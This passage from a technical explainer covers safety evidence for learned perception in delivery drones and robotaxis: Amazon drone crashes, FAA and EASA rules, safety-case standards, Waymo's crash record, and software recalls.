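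The new loss alone reduced near collisions slightly. Generating training images by weight reduced them by 33%, and combining the two reduced them by 37%. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing better training images, which a developer can do without changing the network. Every encounter in this set led to a near collision without the system, so the risk ratio is the share that still did with it. With both changes, a detector with a risk ratio of 0.40 would improve to about 0.25.

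The test was easier than real flight. Both aircraft flew in straight lines before any avoidance. Once the network had detected an intruder, the drone obtained the rest of the intruder's state by interrogating it electronically, which works only if the intruder carries suitable equipment. Every encounter would have led to a near collision without avoidance, so the test couldn't reveal near collisions that the system itself causes. Corso and colleagues treat false alarms as a matter of efficiency, but a drone that dives to avoid a non-existent aircraft may hit a wire. Their model also assumes that errors depend only on the current state, which excludes trackers that combine several frames. They state that the method gives no safety guarantee.

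A follow-up, *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023), reverses the calculation to find the combinations of camera field of view and detection probability that keep the collision risk acceptable, which a designer or regulator can then use as requirements. The researchers used the earlier networks to build a deliberately pessimistic model of detection at each distance, checked it on 200 encounters, and then simulated 10,000 random encounters for each combination. That many encounters are enough to estimate a near-collision probability of 10% to within about 0.6 percentage points. The requirements still depend on how good the encounter model and the assumption about detection are.

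### The crash in Huntington Woods

On 20 November 2026, an Amazon drone crashed in the Detroit suburb of Huntington Woods after making a delivery. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported in a preliminary notice that the drone struck a fibre cable and a garage and became tangled in power lines during take-off. Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026) reproduces the notice from an Ars Technica report.

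The customer, Jim Brennan, who was watching, told a local television station that he realised the drone would come up beneath a wire, and that after the impact it flew "like a sick bird". Kimmins (2026), in *Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*, adds that the cable knocked off a propeller and that the crash damaged a neighbour's roof. Amazon said that nobody was hurt. The FAA opened an investigation on 23 November. CNBC reported that the NTSB was gathering information before deciding whether to investigate, but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* lists it as already investigating.

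Ars Technica points out that the MK30 has sense-and-avoid technology and clearly failed to avoid the cable, but none of these accounts establishes why. The sensors may not have registered something so thin, the software may have discarded the reading as noise, or the drone may have climbed without checking the space above. The first explanation would call for a different sensor, the second for changes to the perception software, and the third for a different climb procedure.

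Amazon says its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day. At that rate, a fault that causes one crash in a million flights would cause about two crashes a year.

### Earlier Amazon crashes

In December 2024, two MK30 drones crashed at a test range in Oregon after shutting down their propellers in mid-air. DroneDJ (2025) reports that a software change had made the lidar more sensitive, and in rain it falsely indicated that the drones were on the ground. The NTSB attributed the loss of power to this incorrect altitude reading. This was a closed-loop failure, in which a wrong estimate triggered an action that the drone could not reverse, although nothing in the finding implicates a neural network.

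The previous model, the MK27, also had two metal prongs, called squat switches, that the ground pushed in on landing. Bloomberg reported that Amazon had left them off the MK30. A switch that needs physical contact is unlikely to fail in rain for the same reason as a lidar, so requiring both to detect the ground before shutdown would probably have kept the propellers turning. Amazon called the reporting "misleading" and rejected the assumption that the old system would have prevented the accidents, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*. The company said it had since added "multiple sensor inputs" to prevent false readings.

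On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. According to the crane operator's account in the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*, the crew had raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00 that morning, and the first drone struck it at 9:49. The operator stopped work and was examining the damage when the second drone hit the stationary crane.

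The timing suggests that the drones could not have relied on a map to show the crane. Two collisions are also unlikely to be bad luck. If each drone independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of hitting such a crane, both would hit it one time in a million. A shared cause is far more likely, though it could lie in the sensors, the perception software or the planned route. The second collision also shows the value of warning every other drone in the area after a crash.

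The closest precedent for Michigan happened in Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025. Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* reports that, according to Amazon, an MK30 had just completed a delivery when it clipped a thin overhead internet cable and made a "safe contingent landing". The FAA investigated, but the NTSB chose not to, according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. A few months later, another MK30 struck an apartment building in Richardson, near Dallas. Federal investigations into the Arizona and Texas collisions were still open when the Michigan drone crashed. Whatever the investigators conclude, two cable strikes a year apart, both just after a delivery, are a good reason to specifically test climbs beneath wires.

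### Part 108 and aircraft that don't broadcast

US operators currently need individual permission, such as an exemption, to fly drones beyond visual line of sight. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace this with general rules. The agency published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and must by law issue the final rule by 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not issued it as of 3 December, and that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the text since 10 July.

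The proposal would affect learned perception mainly through its right-of-way rules. Under certain conditions, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative would have to give way to a drone. The drone could then rely mostly on a radio receiver. This requirement would not apply to aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busy airports (Classes B and C), or over the most densely populated areas. Cameras and neural networks would matter most in these cases, because the drone could not assume that an aircraft that is not broadcasting would give way, and would need another way to detect it or keep out of its path.

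The proposal would have manufacturers declare that their drones meet industry standards accepted by the FAA. Those standards would therefore largely determine how much proof a neural network needs. A risk ratio like the one in F3442 limits near collisions with aircraft but doesn't cover cables.

Drones can carry few sensors, which is the practical argument for giving them priority over aircraft that do not broadcast their position. But pilots are poorly placed to avoid drones, because a drone 2 m wide at 960 m looks about as wide as a 1.5 mm speck at arm's length. Flying reports that the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association has cited Amazon's crashes in opposing the proposal. The FAA reopened public comment on this part of the rule in January 2026. Ryan notes that the Government Accountability Office later reported gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed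 aircraft.

### EASA's guidance on machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses the learned component directly in its March 2024 concept paper. The agency expects developers of machine-learning systems in aviation to define the component's operational design domain and show that the training and test data cover it. They must also estimate how well the network will perform on new data, test its stability when inputs change slightly, and verify it again on the hardware that will fly. A safety assessment must connect the network's performance to failures of the aircraft, and monitoring in operation must detect inputs outside the domain.

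Part of this evidence is statistical. Suppose a detector misses 2% of aircraft in 10,000 independent test images. Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true miss rate is at most 3.2% on images of the same kind. This result covers only the detector, so the safety assessment must also cover how long misses last and whether the drone can manoeuvre in time.

The guidance covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) or work in a team with one (Level 2). It leaves out Level 3, in which the system acts without continuous human supervision. A drone that chooses its own landing spot while one operator watches over a fleet may well be Level 3. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on turning the guidance into formal specifications, again for Levels 1 and 2. A developer can follow the guidance's methods for a more autonomous drone, but they are not an agreed route to approval.

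## Building the safety case for a car and checking it against its record

Proofs, error tables, simulations and monitors each support part of the claim that a vehicle is safe. A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its writers start with a claim about the whole vehicle and divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one with a test, a calculation or a record. They also list their assumptions so that a reviewer can look for the weakest step.

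### A short safety case for emergency braking

The braking car from the earlier examples travels at 20 m/s and brakes fully once a detection places a stationary obstacle within 40 m. Suppose its operational design domain is dry roads in daylight at speeds up to 20 m/s. The earlier target for stationary obstacles still applies, so at most one approach in a million may end in a crash.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Observation that would refute it |
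|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim: at most one approach in a million ends in a crash | the claims below | they cover every cause of such a crash | a crash in the first 10,000 approaches |
| Exposure: the car approaches an obstacle at most once every 100 hours | driving logs | the logs come from the roads where the car will work | a higher rate in a new city |
| Perception: except in one approach in a million, it overestimates the gap by at most 3 m and misses at most two frames in a row | recorded approaches, sorted by light and type of obstacle | the approaches represent real use | three misses in a row within a few thousand approaches |
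| Planning: the car brakes fully whenever perception places an obstacle within 40 m | closed-loop runs with the true obstacle position | the runs include the situations that confuse the planner | one run in which it does not brake |
| Braking: the car stops within 31 m of where the camera took the triggering image | track tests that include the computing delay | tyres, brakes and road are as good as in the tests | one longer stop |
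| Domain: the car slows down or stops before conditions become unsuitable | tests of the run-time monitor | engineers have listed every harmful condition | a failure in a condition that nobody listed |

A single run that violates the planning or braking claim refutes it, because neither claim allows exceptions. The top claim allows rare crashes, so one crash cannot disprove it. But if the claim were true, the probability of a crash in the first 10,000 approaches would be at most 1%.

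The perception claim is the hardest to support. By the earlier rule for runs without a failure, supporting it would take about three million approaches, or 300 million hours of ordinary driving. Engineers might stage 3,000 approaches on a track without a failure, which would support a limit of one failure in 1,000. Adding a radar that passes a similar test would lower the limit to one in a million only if the two sensors fail independently. If a tenth of camera failures also disable the radar, as in the earlier monitor example, the limit is one in 10,000, which is 100 times too high. The manufacturer must then find evidence of independence or make a weaker top claim.

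In the safety case, an accuracy score belongs with the evidence for the perception claim. It can show that a new network is no worse than the old one on standard images, or that it performs badly at dusk. But the score doesn't measure how long the network goes on missing an object, so it can't establish the claim.

Recorded approaches are much better evidence, and an open-loop test is reasonable for this claim. Until the car brakes, it holds its speed and lane regardless of what perception outputs, so the recording contains nearly the same images the car's camera would capture. Once the car brakes, its front dips and the camera view shifts. If perception then loses the obstacle, the planner might release the brakes. The planning and braking claims therefore need closed-loop evidence, as does any claim that perception keeps detecting the obstacle until the car has stopped.

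A car that braked for every shadow would satisfy all six claims in the table, so a full safety case also needs a seventh claim that limits false alarms based on the risk of a rear-end crash.

### What the standards ask for

Five documents shape most safety cases for learned perception in cars. One is Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York. The other four come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and UL, a US safety-standards organisation.

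| Document | Subject | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software | a risk level for each hazard, stricter development at higher levels, and a safety case |
| ISO 21448 | hazards from a system that works as designed but not well enough, and from foreseeable misuse | a search for the conditions that trigger them, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
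| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | safety requirements for the component and its data, and an argument that it meets them |
| UL 4600 | the complete autonomous vehicle and its support | a safety case that covers a long list of topics, independent assessment, and measurements in use |
| AMLAS | one machine-learning component | an argument and evidence for each of six stages of development |

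Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily people could control it. The ratings determine a level from A to D, with D the strictest. A driverless car has no driver to correct a fault, so its manufacturer can seldom claim that a hazard is easy to control.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction in this sense, such as a network overlooking a pedestrian in low sun. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them, and it aims to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups. When Dreossi and colleagues found that AlexNet missed a vehicle standing between two lanes, they moved a scenario from the unknown hazardous group to the known one. Developers could then retrain the network or exclude the situation.

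ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, connects these two standards to machine learning. In the braking example, engineers would use it to turn the 31 m stopping distance into limits on the network's errors and to justify the images they use to test the network against those limits.

AMLAS sets out the same work in the most detail:

1. Engineers define the network's role in the vehicle and take its safety requirements from the hazard analysis.
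2. They turn these into measurable requirements, such as no more than two misses in a row in any listed light condition.
3. They show that the training and test data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. They train the network and explain their choices.
5. They verify it on data that the developers have not used.
6. They install it in the vehicle, test the combination, and plan how to detect wrong outputs in use.

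Accuracy scores provide evidence mainly in stages 4 and 5. A team that stopped there would have no closed-loop evidence at all.

UL 4600 sets no pass mark or required mileage. A manufacturer can conform to it with a modest top claim, so it helps to check that claim before asking whether the safety case follows the standard. The most useful part of the standard is probably the safety performance indicator, a measurement that shows whether a claim still holds in operation. For the braking car, engineers could count how often the first detection comes when the gap is already below 31 m, which could reveal a false perception claim before anyone is hurt.

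None of the five requires a formal proof. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of software at levels C and D, among other methods, and AMLAS accepts it alongside testing.

### What UN, EU and US rules require

The UN regulation of June 2026 requires a safety case. Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles after approval and operate a safety management system that the authorities audit. The rules on virtual testing described earlier apply to the simulations manufacturers submit as evidence.

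The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires much the same content. Manufacturers must analyse the hazards, explain their safety concept and show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The approval authority audits this material and runs its own tests. The regulation suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify a different measure. Showing from driving data alone that a system meets this limit would take about 30 million hours without a death. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven about 11 million driverless hours by June 2026, assuming an average speed of 25 mph.

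In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which includes a test of how well an automated system drives. Federal rules also do not require a safety case. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) relies on compulsory crash reports, defect investigations and recalls. It aims to finish competency standards for automated vehicles before the current presidential term ends, according to TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*.

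States can add their own conditions. California DMV regulations require a manufacturer to get the department's approval before it deploys an autonomous vehicle on public roads. The state approved new rules on 28 April 2026. They require a light vehicle to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). Automotive Fleet reports that the rules also include stricter criteria for safety readiness and broader data reporting.

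Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety by itself, so most of the evidence has to come from the rest of the application. At the human injury-crash rate that Waymo uses for comparison, 3.77 per million miles, a car would have an 83% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A car with a crash rate five times as high would still have a 39% chance.

No UN, EU or US federal rule requires manufacturers to prove mathematically that a vehicle is safe. Manufacturers may offer a proof as evidence, and an assessor would then need to examine the proof's assumptions about perception.

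### Waymo's crash record

Once a car is in service, its record tests the top claim. Waymo describes its published crash figures as a check in hindsight on a decision it bases on its safety case. The figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
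|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same counties, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo takes their crashes from police records, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo does not adjust for the time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

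People also fail to report many crashes to police, so Waymo raises the human rate using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%, so the main finding doesn't depend on it.

The injury figure is based on about 182 Waymo crashes, compared with about 1,023 expected for human drivers. Allowing for chance variation in the crash count, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. For serious injuries, there were only about three crashes against an expected 58, and the interval is 85% to 99%. Neither interval accounts for errors in the human benchmark, and Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists.

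The human benchmark strongly affects the results for individual cities. Waymo's injury-crash rates in San Francisco and Phoenix are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but it reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix. The reductions differ because the human rate it uses for San Francisco is more than three times the rate it uses for Phoenix.

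Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made their own comparison using crashes from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that they removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers had over the same distance. There were 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's figure.

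The overall crash rate was 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. IIHS counted many crashes without injuries, so these figures don't contradict Waymo's. But they show that the advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on which crashes and which human drivers the comparison includes.

IIHS relies partly on Waymo's own data, because the mileage comes from Waymo, which publishes it voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS concludes that federal crash reporting is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

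The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety has raised other objections, reported in thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. One is that Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, so fewer people are there to be injured in a crash. Waymo replies that this is unlikely to explain such a large reduction, since its cars could still injure people outside them. The airbag figures support this reply, since they show the same 82% reduction and Waymo says its airbags deploy even in an empty car.

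The precision of the comparison depends on how many crashes Waymo's cars have had, not on their share of annual national mileage, which the group also points out is tiny. But the record is still short for deaths, since at the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three over the same distance.

### What crash counts reveal about braking

Waymo's breakdown by crash type bears more directly on the braking case:

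| Injury crashes | Waymo | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 15 | 404 |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 88 | 169 |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total and show one of the smallest reductions. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, so the 88 include crashes where another driver hit a Waymo car from behind. A high share of those could result from either inattentive drivers or sudden braking by the Waymo cars. To test the claim about false alarms, an engineer would have to check whether the Waymo car had a good reason to brake in each case.

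Investigators can use a single crash to test the other claims if they have the car's data. In January 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026). Investigators could tell which claim had failed, or whether the child had appeared too close for any car to stop, if they knew when the child became visible, when perception reported a person, when the planner commanded braking and when the car began to slow.

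### Failures that the crash rate does not show

Most of the failures that led to recalls in 2025 and 2026 caused no collision. A recall is a formal correction of a safety defect, and for a robotaxi fleet it usually means a software update. Manufacturers write the recall reports and NHTSA publishes them, so the causes given below are the ones the companies reported.

**School buses.** US drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for the bus, then drove on too early. The cars had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users intended to do, and the software in some cars then calculated that they were blocking a vehicle and should move.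 The original fault was therefore in prediction and planning, since the cars had recognised the bus well enough to begin stopping for it.

Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. Its cars were involved in further incidents with school buses in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, which the NTSB began to investigate. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix. It is unknown whether the same fault, a different one or both caused these later incidents. Waymo says in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) that it has had no citations since March, but a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

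In April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car had detected water that might be too deep and slowed down, but it didn't stop. The failure was in deciding what to do after detecting the water. More accurate water detection would not have prevented it unless the car had also established the depth. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain by keeping its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

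**Closed freeway lanes.** NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, on two days in April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times. Waymo attributes this to a failure to recognise the signs, which points to a perception fault. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The report doesn't separate the first, a planning fault, from the second, a perception fault.

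The repaired software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Even if the incidents had stopped, nobody outside the company could have told which of these changes had stopped them.

All of Waymo's driverless cars had the new software by 29 June, but three of them still entered an active closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways from 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and incursions that had recurred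 despite corrective actions. Waymo said the Route 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the company also paused freeway rides in its other markets, and that the halt to its California freeway service was the second that year. The published accounts do not establish whether perception, prediction or planning failed in either November incident.

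On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company, drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. Zoox then recalled the software in all 105 of its cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox describes software that may not "detect and respond to" heavy smoke. Perception was probably involved, since the car reacted late and abruptly, but this wording also covers a planner that received a warning and did not act on it. Zoox found no other such event.

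Shortly before the recall, the top US vehicle-safety official described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). California's new rules address part of this problem without relying on perception. They ban driverless cars from an emergency area until the incident ends and require cars already inside to leave. The rules can't help in the minutes before someone marks out the area.

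### How a safe average can hide a repeatable failure

A crash rate is an average over all driving, so a failure in a rare situation hardly changes it. Suppose a fleet with Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles drives 100 million miles and meets a confusing lane closure once per million miles. Its cars enter the closed lanes all 100 times, and one entry in 20 injures someone. This adds only five injury crashes, which raises the rate to 0.72 and reduces the advantage over human drivers from 82% to 81%. That change is too small to distinguish from chance variation.

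The calculation supports both the company and the regulator. On average, replacing human drivers with this fleet would still prevent most injury crashes. But that average doesn't measure the risk to a road worker behind the cones, and a single well-documented entry into a closed lane would disprove any claim in the safety case that the car stays out of such lanes.

The published comparison excludes Waymo's freeway incidents because its human benchmark covers only ordinary streets. The 82% figure therefore doesn't measure whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, where a mistake at high speed is likely to do more harm.

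Failures also cluster because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake, as the seven entries on one day in May suggest. When a person misreads a closure, the next driver may well read it correctly. A fleet's safe miles are therefore weaker evidence about a new situation than they seem, since a thousand cars may all have driven safely without meeting a situation in which they would all fail.

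Regulators can use the same reasoning to judge how serious a single report is. After a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta, NHTSA noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and considered it highly likely that similar incidents had happened earlier. Waymo later linked 12 citations to the fault, all issued between 25 September and 14 November 2025. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles, a pattern that injury data alone would not have revealed.

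### After a software update

Waymo's cars passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, and the release that introduced the school-bus fault followed in August, so all those miles were evidence about earlier software. The feature that caused the fault had been present throughout, but it was harmless until a change to another part of the program altered the predictions it used.

An update doesn't cancel all the earlier evidence. Engineers can go through the safety case and ask which claims depend on what has changed:

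| Change | Evidence that still applies | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| New perception network | brake tests, planning tests with true obstacle positions | error rates, lengths of misses, closed-loop tests of the whole car |
| New prediction or planning software | brake tests, perception errors in situations the car still meets in the same way | planning tests, closed-loop tests, perception errors wherever the new software takes the car |
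| New city | brake tests on similar roads | exposure, perception errors in local conditions, limits of the domain |

A comparison of the old and new versions on the same simulated scenes can carry some statistical evidence across. The new version can fail only in scenes where the old one also failed or in scenes where the old one passed, so

P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(new version fails where the old one passed)

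If 10,000 random scenes contain no new failure, the last term is at most 0.03% with 95% confidence. But if a school bus appears in only one scene in 100,000, about 90% of such samples would contain no school bus and could not reveal a fault like Waymo's. Engineers therefore need to test rare situations deliberately, including those that seem unrelated to the change.

Driving after the release provides a further check. Between July 2025 and June 2026 Waymo's fleet averaged about 3.5 million miles a week, so a release used for four weeks would cover about 14 million miles. Human drivers would have about 53 injury crashes in that distance and Waymo's cars about nine, so a return to the human rate would be obvious. Serious injuries are too rare for this check, because a release as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of causing none in four weeks, and a release twice as dangerous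 as the previous one would probably be indistinguishable from it.

A repair needs its own test in the situation where the car failed. To show with 95% confidence that its cars now wrongly pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 such buses while running the repaired software, without wrongly passing any. It would have to count these encounters from the cars' own recordings, because citations don't show how many buses the cars met or how many they wrongly passed without being seen.
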